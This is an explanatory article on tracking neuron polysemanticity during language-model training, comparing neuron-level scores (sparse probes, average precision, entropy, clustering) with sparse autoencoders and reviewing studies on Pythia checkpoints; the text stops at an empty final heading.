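# Tracking polysemanticity during training: sparse autoencoders compared with neuron-level analysis

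## Neurons, features and what it means to track polysemanticity

A neuron in a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a well-known example from earlier work on image models, a neuron that fires for certain animal faces and also for the bodies of cars. Language models have many such neurons. They make it harder to explain a model by explaining its parts, because any of several unrelated triggers in the text could have made a given neuron fire.

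Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* that studies often look only at the finished model. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) after a stretch of text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and gradient descent changes them in small steps, each of which lowers the prediction error, or loss, on a batch of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Tracking polysemanticity means loading a series of checkpoints, running the same text through each, and comparing their internal activity. Researchers can compare the neurons directly, or they can train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE rebuilds a layer's activity using a large set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time.

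### Neurons and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers, that passes from layer to layer and is called the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, read from the stream and write their output back into it (Zhao, Yang et al., 2024, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*). The other main kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector that it adds back to the stream. The simplest such nonlinear function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here, a neuron is one of the numbers the nonlinear function outputs.

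A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. This also makes polysemanticity hard to define, because counting the features a neuron responds to requires deciding what counts as one feature.

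"Unrelated" is no easier to define. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a clear case: if two properties occur independently in the data, a neuron that combines them is polysemantic. In real text, properties may not be independent. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that, in language, the inputs behind an apparently mixed response may share a word form. A neuron that fires on river banks and on savings banks could be responding to the word "bank".

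### Three features in two neurons

For example, a layer with two ReLU neurons could represent three features: whether the text is in French, whether it mentions a dog, and whether it is Python code. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A feature that is present adds a pair of numbers, called its direction, to the inputs of the two neurons: (1, 1) for French, (1, −1) for dog and (−1, 1) for Python. Each neuron sums its inputs and applies the ReLU.

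| Features present | Input to the neurons | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Python | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and Python | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 fires on French and dogs, and neuron 2 fires on French and Python. Both are polysemantic, and neither activation alone distinguishes the neuron's two triggers. But if an input has exactly one of the three features, a later layer can recover it exactly from the two activations, n₁ and n₂, computing French as ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), dog as ReLU(n₁ − n₂) and Python as ReLU(n₂ − n₁). When a dog appears in Python code, the two features cancel and both activations are zero. They are also zero when none of the three features is present, so no decoder could separate the two cases.

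The round numbers are for convenience, but gradient descent does arrive at this code. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When each feature was present in roughly 20 to 50 per cent of inputs, the three most important features got a neuron each and the next three shared two neurons in the pattern above. With more common features every neuron was monosemantic, meaning that it responded to one feature only. At 5 to 8 per cent, every neuron was polysemantic. (They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so these are the best solutions, not necessarily typical ones.)

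The layer in the table is in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. If two features lie along the two neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original code exactly.

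*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives a less artificial example, a small network that multiplies two numbers x and y. A natural method is to approximate the squares of x + y and x − y and subtract one from the other. Every neuron then depends on both x and y, so a researcher who varied one input at a time might well call it polysemantic, even though the network has only two features and ample room to represent both. The post includes no demonstration of this in a real model, and its claim that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity people observe is a guess. Superposition is therefore one possible explanation for observed polysemanticity, and probably an important one.

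### Crowding

Why would training produce superposition at all? Elhage and colleagues answer with a formula. Consider a network that must squeeze features into a smaller hidden layer and then rebuild them. If the network is purely linear, its loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, and it grows whenever two directions overlap. In a linear network the interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature brings in, so the network keeps the most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest.

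A ReLU on the output favors storing more features, because it removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active. The remaining error comes from features being active together, which hardly ever happens when they are rare. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, like dog and Python above. If each is present independently with probability p, storing one and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p, while storing both gives 2p². For features present on one input in a hundred, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

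On this account, polysemanticity arises because features have to share limited space, so it should increase with the number of features a layer has learned. It should be modest while the model has learned only the most common patterns, and greater once rarer ones have to share. Elhage and colleagues asked whether superposition comes early in training or only later, when it becomes hard to fit in more features, but they left the question open. In one of their toy models, features jumped between different shares of a dimension, and the loss dropped suddenly at each jump. This made them suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps. In another, with six features in three dimensions, the network first found a linear solution, similar to that of principal component analysis, and only then moved to a better nonlinear one.

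That sequence fits the idea that superposition arrives late, but it is weak evidence for a claim about neurons. The hidden layers in both experiments were linear, so the results concern overlap between directions and do not show what any individual neuron responded to.

### Accidents of initialisation

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) give a rival account in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showing with theory and experiments that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Because the weights start out random, one neuron happens to be slightly better aligned with a given feature than the others are, and training amplifies that difference. If something also favours sparse activity, such as regularisation (a penalty that discourages large values) or noise in the neurons, that neuron tends to become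 the only one that represents the feature. Sometimes the same neuron starts out best aligned with two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen its alignment with both.

With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with the same leading neuron, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand features and ten thousand neurons therefore give about 50 collisions, even though the layer has ten times as many neurons as features. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of the mathematics, a constant fraction of collisions ends in polysemantic neurons. A collision can survive if the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, because a ReLU on the output then removes the interference between them and the loss gives no reason to separate them. This assumes that the two features seldom occur together. If they often did, the errors would add up and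 training would have something to correct.

If polysemanticity starts with chance collisions at initialization, the pairs of features that will share a neuron should be partly predictable from the initial weights, and a new random seed should produce different pairs. If crowding is the cause, the pairs should be more similar across seeds. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlations between features strongly influenced which ones ended up sharing, and those correlations come from the data, which don't change with the seed. The two causes should also respond differently to width, because doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of chance collisions, whereas crowding should stop once there are enough neurons for every feature. Both causes can operate in the same network, which makes these tests harder to interpret.

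Toy models can also become more monosemantic during training. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), the number of monosemantic neurons in the largest models kept rising after the loss had levelled off. The proposed reason is that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which got their own neurons but barely affected the loss. If language models behave similarly, a flat loss curve would not show that polysemanticity has stopped changing. The paper also reports that starting networks with negative biases (a bias is a constant added to a neuron's input) made them more monosemantic without increasing the loss, so the loss alone does not determine how polysemantic a network will be.

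### Three different questions

"Does polysemanticity rise or fall during training?" can mean at least three things: how many features a neuron responds to, which features exist at a given step, and whether a given unit keeps its meaning. The layer in the table shows how these readings can lead to different answers.

Suppose that the directions for dog and Python swap between two checkpoints, so that neuron 1 now fires on French and Python, and neuron 2 on French and dogs. Each neuron still responds to two features and the layer still represents the same three, so a count of features per neuron would not change, even though each neuron now responds to a different pair. Suppose instead that the layer loses French. Neuron 1 then fires only on dogs and neuron 2 only on Python, so polysemanticity has vanished, but only because the layer represents less. A falling count could mean that the layer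 has separated its features across neurons or that it has lost some of them, and one cannot tell which without a list of the features.

Neuron-level measures bear most directly on how many features a neuron represents, and SAEs could come closer to listing those features. Neither method guarantees that the units it tracks keep the same meaning during training. Xu and colleagues followed SAE latents with the same index through successive checkpoints and found that some changed meaning.

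### Which coordinates mean anything

All of this assumes that an individual coordinate is worth examining. For MLP neurons there is a reason to think so: the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Applied to (1, −1), it returns (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the axes affect what the layer computes, features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Features do not always line up with it, however, as the polysemantic neurons in their own networks show.

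The residual stream has no such function acting on each coordinate separately. They argue that one could multiply its vectors by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that read them, and have a model that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates. The number of features per coordinate would change even though the model's behaviour did not. Researchers who study the stream therefore need another way to find meaningful directions, such as SAEs, which Xu and colleagues trained on the residual stream. When a study of MLP neurons and an SAE study of the residual stream reach different conclusions about training, the cause may be that they examined different parts of the model.

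### Public checkpoints

Outside researchers depend on the checkpoints that a model's developer releases. The standard resource is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of models that the research group EleutherAI designed for studying training. It has eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, in two versions each, with 154 checkpoints for every model. All the models in a version saw the same data in the same order. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues surveyed other public families, counted the checkpoints of the model with the fewest in each, and found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. Xu and colleagues also used a set of GPT-2 models with intermediate checkpoints from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints for its OLMo models.

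The spacing of checkpoints matters as well as their number. Pythia has checkpoints at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The first eleven cover about 0.4 per cent of training, the period when incidental polysemanticity should form. Later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so they would miss a change that appeared and disappeared between them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine additional Pythia training runs, each with a different random seed and its own checkpoints, which can be used to test how much the results depend on the initial weights.

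## Measuring polysemanticity one neuron at a time

To score the neurons at a checkpoint, a researcher runs a fixed sample of text through the model once and records every MLP neuron's output on every token in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. A formula then turns each column into a score. The model computes all its layers in the same pass, so covering every layer adds little work. The table can get very wide, though. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined Pythia models ranging from about 12,000 to about 524,000 MLP neurons.

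The sample can be ordinary text, which the researcher searches for whatever makes each neuron fire, or a labelled set that marks where a chosen concept is present. Labelled sets need careful negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the set contains only people's names, a neuron for politics in general will also pass the test, and if the negatives are random words, so will a neuron for people. Some concepts, such as "this is in French", apply to whole passages, so researchers take a neuron's average or maximum activation over the passage. This can make a neuron for French nouns hard to tell from a neuron for French.

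### Sparse probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues proposed sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons. If S is the chosen set of neurons and $a_j$ the activation of neuron j, the probe predicts that the concept is present when

$$b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant b. With k = 1, this is just a threshold on one neuron.

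Choosing S is the hard part, because a layer of 3,072 neurons, the width in the smallest GPT-2, has about 4.8 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They then trained a probe on many of these and repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. For small k, they could also run an exact algorithm to find a provably optimal set from the remaining neurons.

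They scored each probe on text it had not seen. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of true positives that it finds, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

High recall with low precision means that a neuron fires whenever the concept is present but also at other times. The neuron could be polysemantic, or it could represent something broader than the label. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron that fired on all of them, and also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. That neuron may well represent a single grammatical feature that linguists have no name for. High precision with low recall suggests a feature narrower than the label.

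### Average precision and AUROC

A probe with k = 1 has to commit to a threshold. Ranking scores avoid this by sorting the examples by a neuron's activation and checking how near the top the positive ones come. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at the rank of each positive example and averages the results:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{i \text{ positive}} \frac{\text{number of positives down to rank}(i)}{\text{rank}(i)},$$

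where $N_+$ is the number of positives. A neuron that ranks every positive above every negative scores 1. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, computed this for every MLP neuron and 200 word meanings from the dictionary database WordNet. Each meaning had 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 1,000 negative ones. A neuron with no relation to a meaning would therefore score anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the number of positives. This makes raw scores hard to compare between concepts, although it does no harm when comparing checkpoints on the same concept.

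AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example activates the neuron more than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for an unrelated neuron, however common the concept is, but when the concept is rare it can make a neuron look like a better detector than it is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sentences contain the concept and that 100 other sentences activate the neuron more than any of these do. AUROC is then 0.99, but average precision (AP) is only 0.31. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity tests with missing and extra labels on 18 such metrics. AUROC and recall failed, while F1, correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, passed.

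Each of these scores concerns one neuron and one concept. To measure polysemanticity, a researcher has to count the unrelated concepts for which a neuron scores well, and that count depends on both the score threshold and the list of concepts.

### Overlap

Another approach starts from the concepts and asks whether they activate the same neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, took the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept and computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of neurons in every set divided by the number in at least one:

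$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2 \cap \dots \cap T_m|}{|T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_m|}.$$

In Gemma-2-2B, the share of neurons in every set was about 38 per cent for four parts of speech and nearly 9 per cent for 14 topics. The "neurons" here are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons. The gap doesn't show that parts of speech are more entangled than topics, because a neuron has to be in all 14 sets to count for topics but in only four to count for parts of speech. A neuron that is strongly active on all text would also appear in every set, whether or not it has several meanings.

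*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identified the top 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 for each of the two classes in IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, and found that the two groups overlapped by more than 60 per cent. Two random selections of that size would share about 30 per cent of their neurons. Positive and negative reviews also have much in common, so many of the shared neurons may respond to film reviews in general.

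Fereidouni and colleagues consider overlap too coarse, since a neuron can be active for several concepts but at different strengths. Their alternative compares the whole distribution $f_i$ of a neuron's activations under each of m concepts:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i f_i\right) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 m}},$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The average over Gemma's neurons was 0.343 for parts of speech and 0.405 for topics. They suggest that a neuron with well-separated distributions may still count as monosemantic. That is a different meaning of the word. A neuron that outputs 2 for dogs and 5 for Python code responds to two unrelated features, and a high D only means that its activation is enough to tell them apart.

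### Entropy

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, measure how widely a neuron's activity spreads over the vocabulary. For each token d in the vocabulary, they add up the neuron's activations wherever d occurs and divide by the length of the corpus to get $\mu_d$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d, \qquad p_d = \frac{\mu_d}{\sum_{d'} \mu_{d'}}.$$

If a neuron fires on only one token, H is 0. If it is equally active on n tokens, H is log n, so exp(H) gives a rough effective number of tokens. Common tokens get extra weight because $\mu_d$ divides by the length of the corpus, not by the number of times d occurs. They applied the score to hidden-state coordinates. MLP neurons need an extra step because Pythia's activation function, GELU, can return slightly negative numbers, which must be removed before $p_d$ can be treated as a set of proportions.

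Token entropy measures breadth, which is not the same as polysemanticity. A neuron that fires on all French text has only one feature, but its entropy is higher than that of a neuron with two features that fires on just two unrelated words. Takahashi and colleagues therefore add a semantic entropy. They take the tokens that activate a neuron most, compute how similar each pair is (using the vectors the model assigns to tokens), sort the pairs into bins by similarity, and compute the entropy over the bins. They read a low value as a sign that the tokens are related. But if the tokens are all about equally unrelated, nearly every pair lands in the same bin and the value is also low, so twenty unrelated words could score lower than two groups of ten closely related words.

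### Counting clusters

A more direct method is to collect the examples that activate a neuron strongly, group the ones that resemble each other, and count the groups. What counts as resembling each other is the difficulty. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, uses the neuron's own weights. If h is the vector that enters the MLP layer and w the neuron's input weights, the neuron embedding is

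$$e = h \odot w,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Adding up the coordinates of e gives the neuron's input, apart from any bias, so e shows which parts of h contributed to it. Two sentences that activate the neuron for the same reason should have similar embeddings even if they differ in other ways.

Foote ran 10,000 texts through GPT-2 small and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation. The clustering started with each example in its own cluster and merged the closest clusters until none were within a cosine distance of 0.5. The median distance within clusters was 0.21, compared with 0.31 when clustering on h alone, and the distance between clusters was 0.73, compared with 0.63. One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, but two of them concerned numbers of events, so separate clusters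 can represent related features.

Cluster counts are hard to compare across checkpoints because the vectors h come from the model itself and change as it trains. A distance of 0.5 may separate unrelated texts at one checkpoint and closely related ones at another, so the number of clusters could change even if the neuron kept responding to the same things. Taking the vectors from a fixed outside model would remove this problem, but its measure of similarity might not match what the neuron responds to.

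*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses outside models to identify a neuron's meanings. GPT-4o reads the text excerpts that activate the neuron most, drafts explanations, and splits them into single conditions. A second model turns these conditions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups them. GPT-4o then refines one description from each group over up to five rounds. A description's score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the description. The method gave an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

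Some of these counts are probably too high. The three meanings for one Llama neuron are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Most people would call that one feature at three levels of detail. The descriptions are also incomplete. Their average correlation with neuron activations in Llama was between 0.39 and 0.52, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. The averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical.

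A graded score would handle related clusters better than a count. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines such a score for image models. It adds up the vectors in each group of examples and measures how far the sums diverge, so related groups raise it less. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each language-model neuron several descriptions and a polysemanticity score. Clustering can also find groups where there are none. To account for this, the index in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), also for image models, compares each score with scores from randomised data. Applying this to language models would require repeating the clustering many times for each neuron.

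### A neuron that scores both one and two

Two reasonable measures of polysemanticity can give conflicting scores for the same neuron. In the invented example below, a researcher has run twelve sentences through a model and recorded the neuron's maximum activation on each.

| Sentences | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four in French | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 9 |
| Four with Python code | 7, 6, 6, 5 | 6 |
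| Four in plain English | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The entropy formula works for labelled categories as well as for tokens. The averages give proportions of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the entropy is 0.97 bits and the effective number of categories is 2^0.97, or 1.96. By this score the neuron has almost exactly two meanings. Foote's rule keeps only examples that reach 75 per cent of the maximum, so the threshold here is 7.5. All four Python sentences fall below it, and the French ones presumably form a single cluster, so the cluster count is one.

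AUROC does no better with Python. Each Python sentence activates the neuron more than the four English sentences do and less than the four French ones do, so AUROC for Python is exactly 0.5. That is the score of a neuron unrelated to Python, even though this neuron fires on every Python sentence. If the researcher leaves the French sentences out of the negatives, AUROC rises to 1. A polysemantic neuron's strongest feature can hide its others whenever the negatives include it. To avoid this, a researcher has to label the negatives for the other concepts too, which with many concepts means comparing the concepts pair by pair.

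### Features nobody labelled

Testing neurons on labelled sets can only reveal responses to what someone thought to include. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compound terms such as "social security" by comparing 21 compounds with word pairs that share just one of the two words. They found many neurons that separated the compounds from the other pairs almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

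A neuron can score well on a concept it does detect and still activate mostly on other text. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of arXiv papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

The remedy is to run any neuron that looks interesting over a large unlabelled sample and examine its raw activation counts and its average activation on each token. This takes more computing but no labelling, though someone has to read the results. Some neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete turned out to respond to the sport in general, while the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Language models can do the reading, as in *NeuronScope*, but that method generates eight candidate descriptions for each meaning in each of up to five rounds, so a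 neuron with five meanings can need 200.

Researchers can also test a neuron by switching it off. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model to zero, the model's loss on French text rose by 8 per cent on average, while its loss on other text was nearly unchanged. This shows that the model uses the neuron for French, which activations alone cannot show. But the test needs a separate run for each neuron, and it works less well in large models. The equivalent rise in the 6.9-billion-parameter model was 0.2 per cent.

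None of this can prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because a random sample may not include a sufficiently rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own best examples. They recommend reading the neuron's strongest activations in text where its known feature should be absent, which is slow manual work.

### Weak responses

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations hides the inputs that activate it more weakly. One neuron in the second layer of Pythia 70M fires on many unrelated phrases. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran it over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so those 20 alone would make the neuron look very specific.

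Sampling from the whole range of activations helps, but it requires storing more examples and clustering or reading them. Foote partly did this by keeping the first 100 examples above the threshold instead of the 100 strongest. In one neuron, the clusters then revealed a second behaviour that the main one outnumbered by almost 50 to 1, or about two of the 100 examples. A slightly rarer behaviour could easily have been missing from the sample. The 75 per cent threshold also still excludes weaker responses, such as those of the invented neuron to Python sentences. Adding a few random examples to the top ones is not enough either, as this kind of sampling failed the tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

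### Features spread over several neurons

A score for single neurons will miss a feature that no single neuron represents well. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other things, some of them more strongly than on "social security". But these other triggers differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Foote calls this a significant limitation of clustering too, because clustering treats each neuron separately.

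Sparse probes with larger k can find such groups, but the search gets harder as k grows, and the results are ambiguous. If one neuron predicts a concept poorly and three predict it well, the three may represent it in superposition, or the concept may be a combination of simpler ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could represent living female footballers with one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing football. Another possibility is that each neuron covers a different kind of athlete, which they can rule out by checking whether only one fires at a time. That check doesn't help with the footballers, because all three neurons should fire for them. A sparse probe also leaves out any neuron that duplicates one it already has, so finding every relevant neuron means removing the chosen ones and searching again.

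A neuron's weights and bias can give a hint of polysemanticity with less computation, because the calculation needs only the checkpoint and no text. In an idealised model of neurons that detect many word sequences in superposition, the neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied these two quantities for every neuron and found that the early layers of all seven models stood out. This evidence is indirect, because training could produce large weights and negative biases for other reasons.

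### One word, two meanings

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured how far a shared word form, such as "bank", can be mistaken for polysemanticity by comparing MLP activations for pairs of sentences. The target words in each pair were the same or different, and had the same or different meanings, giving four conditions. The sentences covered 407 nouns and verbs and came from SemCor, a corpus in which people have marked the sense of each word. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning.

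The paper summarises this in a lexical ratio. If M is the average similarity in a condition,

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}.$$

For GPT-2's neurons, the ratio falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. The paper's baseline for GPT-2, which comes from the token vectors before any layer has processed them, is 0.713. The paper takes the first layer's higher ratio as evidence that the neurons don't simply inherit the effect from these vectors, but the difference is only 0.022, and every later layer is below the baseline.

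If the effects of word and meaning on similarity are additive, as the paper's controls suggest they roughly are, the ratio R is the difference between the two effects divided by their sum. The share of similarity that comes from the word is then (1 + R)/2, not R itself. This share is about 87 per cent in GPT-2's first layer and 65 per cent in its last, so sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning even in the last layer.

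Very few neurons distinguish the senses of a word. The paper calls a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for two senses differ by more than twice the pooled standard deviation. Between 0.72 and 0.88 per cent of the neurons in each GPT-2 layer meet this threshold, but some may do so by chance. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3 per cent of neurons with no preference would meet it with five sentences per sense, the study's minimum, but almost none would with the more typical ten.

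On the paper's evidence, word-form detection inflates measures of polysemanticity, but most neurons that look polysemantic still do after a correction for it. For the neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form, although all of these inputs contained words with several meanings. The correction, which lowers the score of neurons that reliably detect a word form, reclassified 10.4 per cent of GPT-2's flagged neurons on average across layers. The paper describes this estimate as conservative because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

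The simplest precaution is to check whether a neuron's top examples share a word, which only requires comparing strings. The full correction requires sense labels, so it is practical only for labelled collections like SemCor. A third option is to remove the directions in activation space that encode word identity. Removing 20 of them closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the same-word and same-meaning conditions in GPT-2 and about 66 per cent in Pythia 1B, but removing 50 reversed the gap, so the number needs tuning. A researcher needs a list of synonyms to find these directions, and would have to find them again at every checkpoint because they change during training.

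## What neuron-level studies have found across checkpoints

A neuron keeps the same position in the weight matrices throughout training, even as its weights change. Neuron 239 in layer 11 is in the same place at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, so a researcher who has scored every neuron at both checkpoints can subtract one set of scores from the other. SAE latents have no fixed identity across checkpoints. Takahashi and colleagues point out that SAEs trained on different checkpoints need extra steps that encourage their latents to line up but cannot guarantee it. Neurons can be matched by position only within one training run. Reordering a layer's neurons together with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so neuron 239 in a run with another random seed is an unrelated unit.

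An index only identifies a set of weights, though, and training can rewrite those weights until the neuron has a different role.

### Fewer neurons for the same task

English verbs agree with their subjects, so "the guard near the doctors" takes "is" and "the guards near the doctors" takes "are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked the neurons responsible for agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. The models learn agreement early. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 1B chose the right verb for both versions of a sentence in 99.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 94.8 per cent at the end of training.

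To find the responsible neurons, they compared sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Call one sentence the base, b, and the other the source, s. $G^b$ is the average log ratio between the probability of the base's correct verb and that of the other verb when the model reads the base. $G^s$ is the same ratio when it reads the source, so it should be negative. For a set C of neurons, they defined

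$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

To test whether the neurons were necessary, the study replaced their activations with their averages and recalculated the ratio. A value of 1 means the model's preference for the correct verb disappeared. To test whether the neurons were sufficient, the study copied in their activations from the source sentence. Here, a value of 1 means the copied activations changed the preference as much as changing the subject itself did.

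They ranked all MLP neurons by an estimate of how much each one's activation at the subject word supports the correct verb. If $C_k$ is the set of the k highest-ranked neurons, then

$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \min(\text{Nec}(C_k), \text{Suff}(C_k)) \ge 50\%\}.$$

$k_{50}$ is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that is at least half necessary and half sufficient. Its values are estimates, interpolated between the powers of two that were tested. The table gives results for Pythia 1B and three of the smaller models, which show how much the runs vary.

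| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In Pythia 1B the set shrank from 555 neurons to 31, but it was smallest at step 18,000. All ten smaller models also ended with a smaller set than they had at step 2,000, although in four of them the set grew between step 50,000 and the end. Two of those four, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes, and their sets grew at the same points in training.

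The overall decrease does not depend on the 50 per cent threshold. Yao and colleagues also calculated how much necessity the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons in Pythia 1B added beyond the attention heads alone. The top 16 neurons supplied 12 per cent of this gain at step 2,000 and 52 per cent at the end of training.

This is a measure of concentration, meaning how many neurons one feature needs, whereas polysemanticity concerns how many features one neuron has. The two are related. If a model has N neurons and F features, and each feature uses s neurons on average, then counting the links between neurons and features from either side gives

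$$\text{average features per neuron} = \frac{sF}{N}.$$

For agreement, s fell by a factor of about 18. If it fell equally for every feature and F stayed the same, the average neuron would have one-eighteenth as many features. But step 2,000 is less than 2 per cent of the way through training, and the model presumably learned many features afterwards. If F also grew 18-fold, the average would not change. The calculation is rough because $k_{50}$ leaves out neurons that contribute to the other half of the effect.

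Some of the remaining neurons look quite specific. Yao and colleagues reduced the final circuit by hand to one attention head and 18 neurons, ten of which act at the subject word. They ran these ten on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 other words, each after "The". All ten fired on plurals and stayed close to zero on everything else. One in layer 12 averaged 2.87 on plurals, −0.08 on singulars and 0.01 on the other words. But two-word inputs are a narrow test, and the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound terms also looked specific until they were tested on a wider range of text.

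### The same index in a different role

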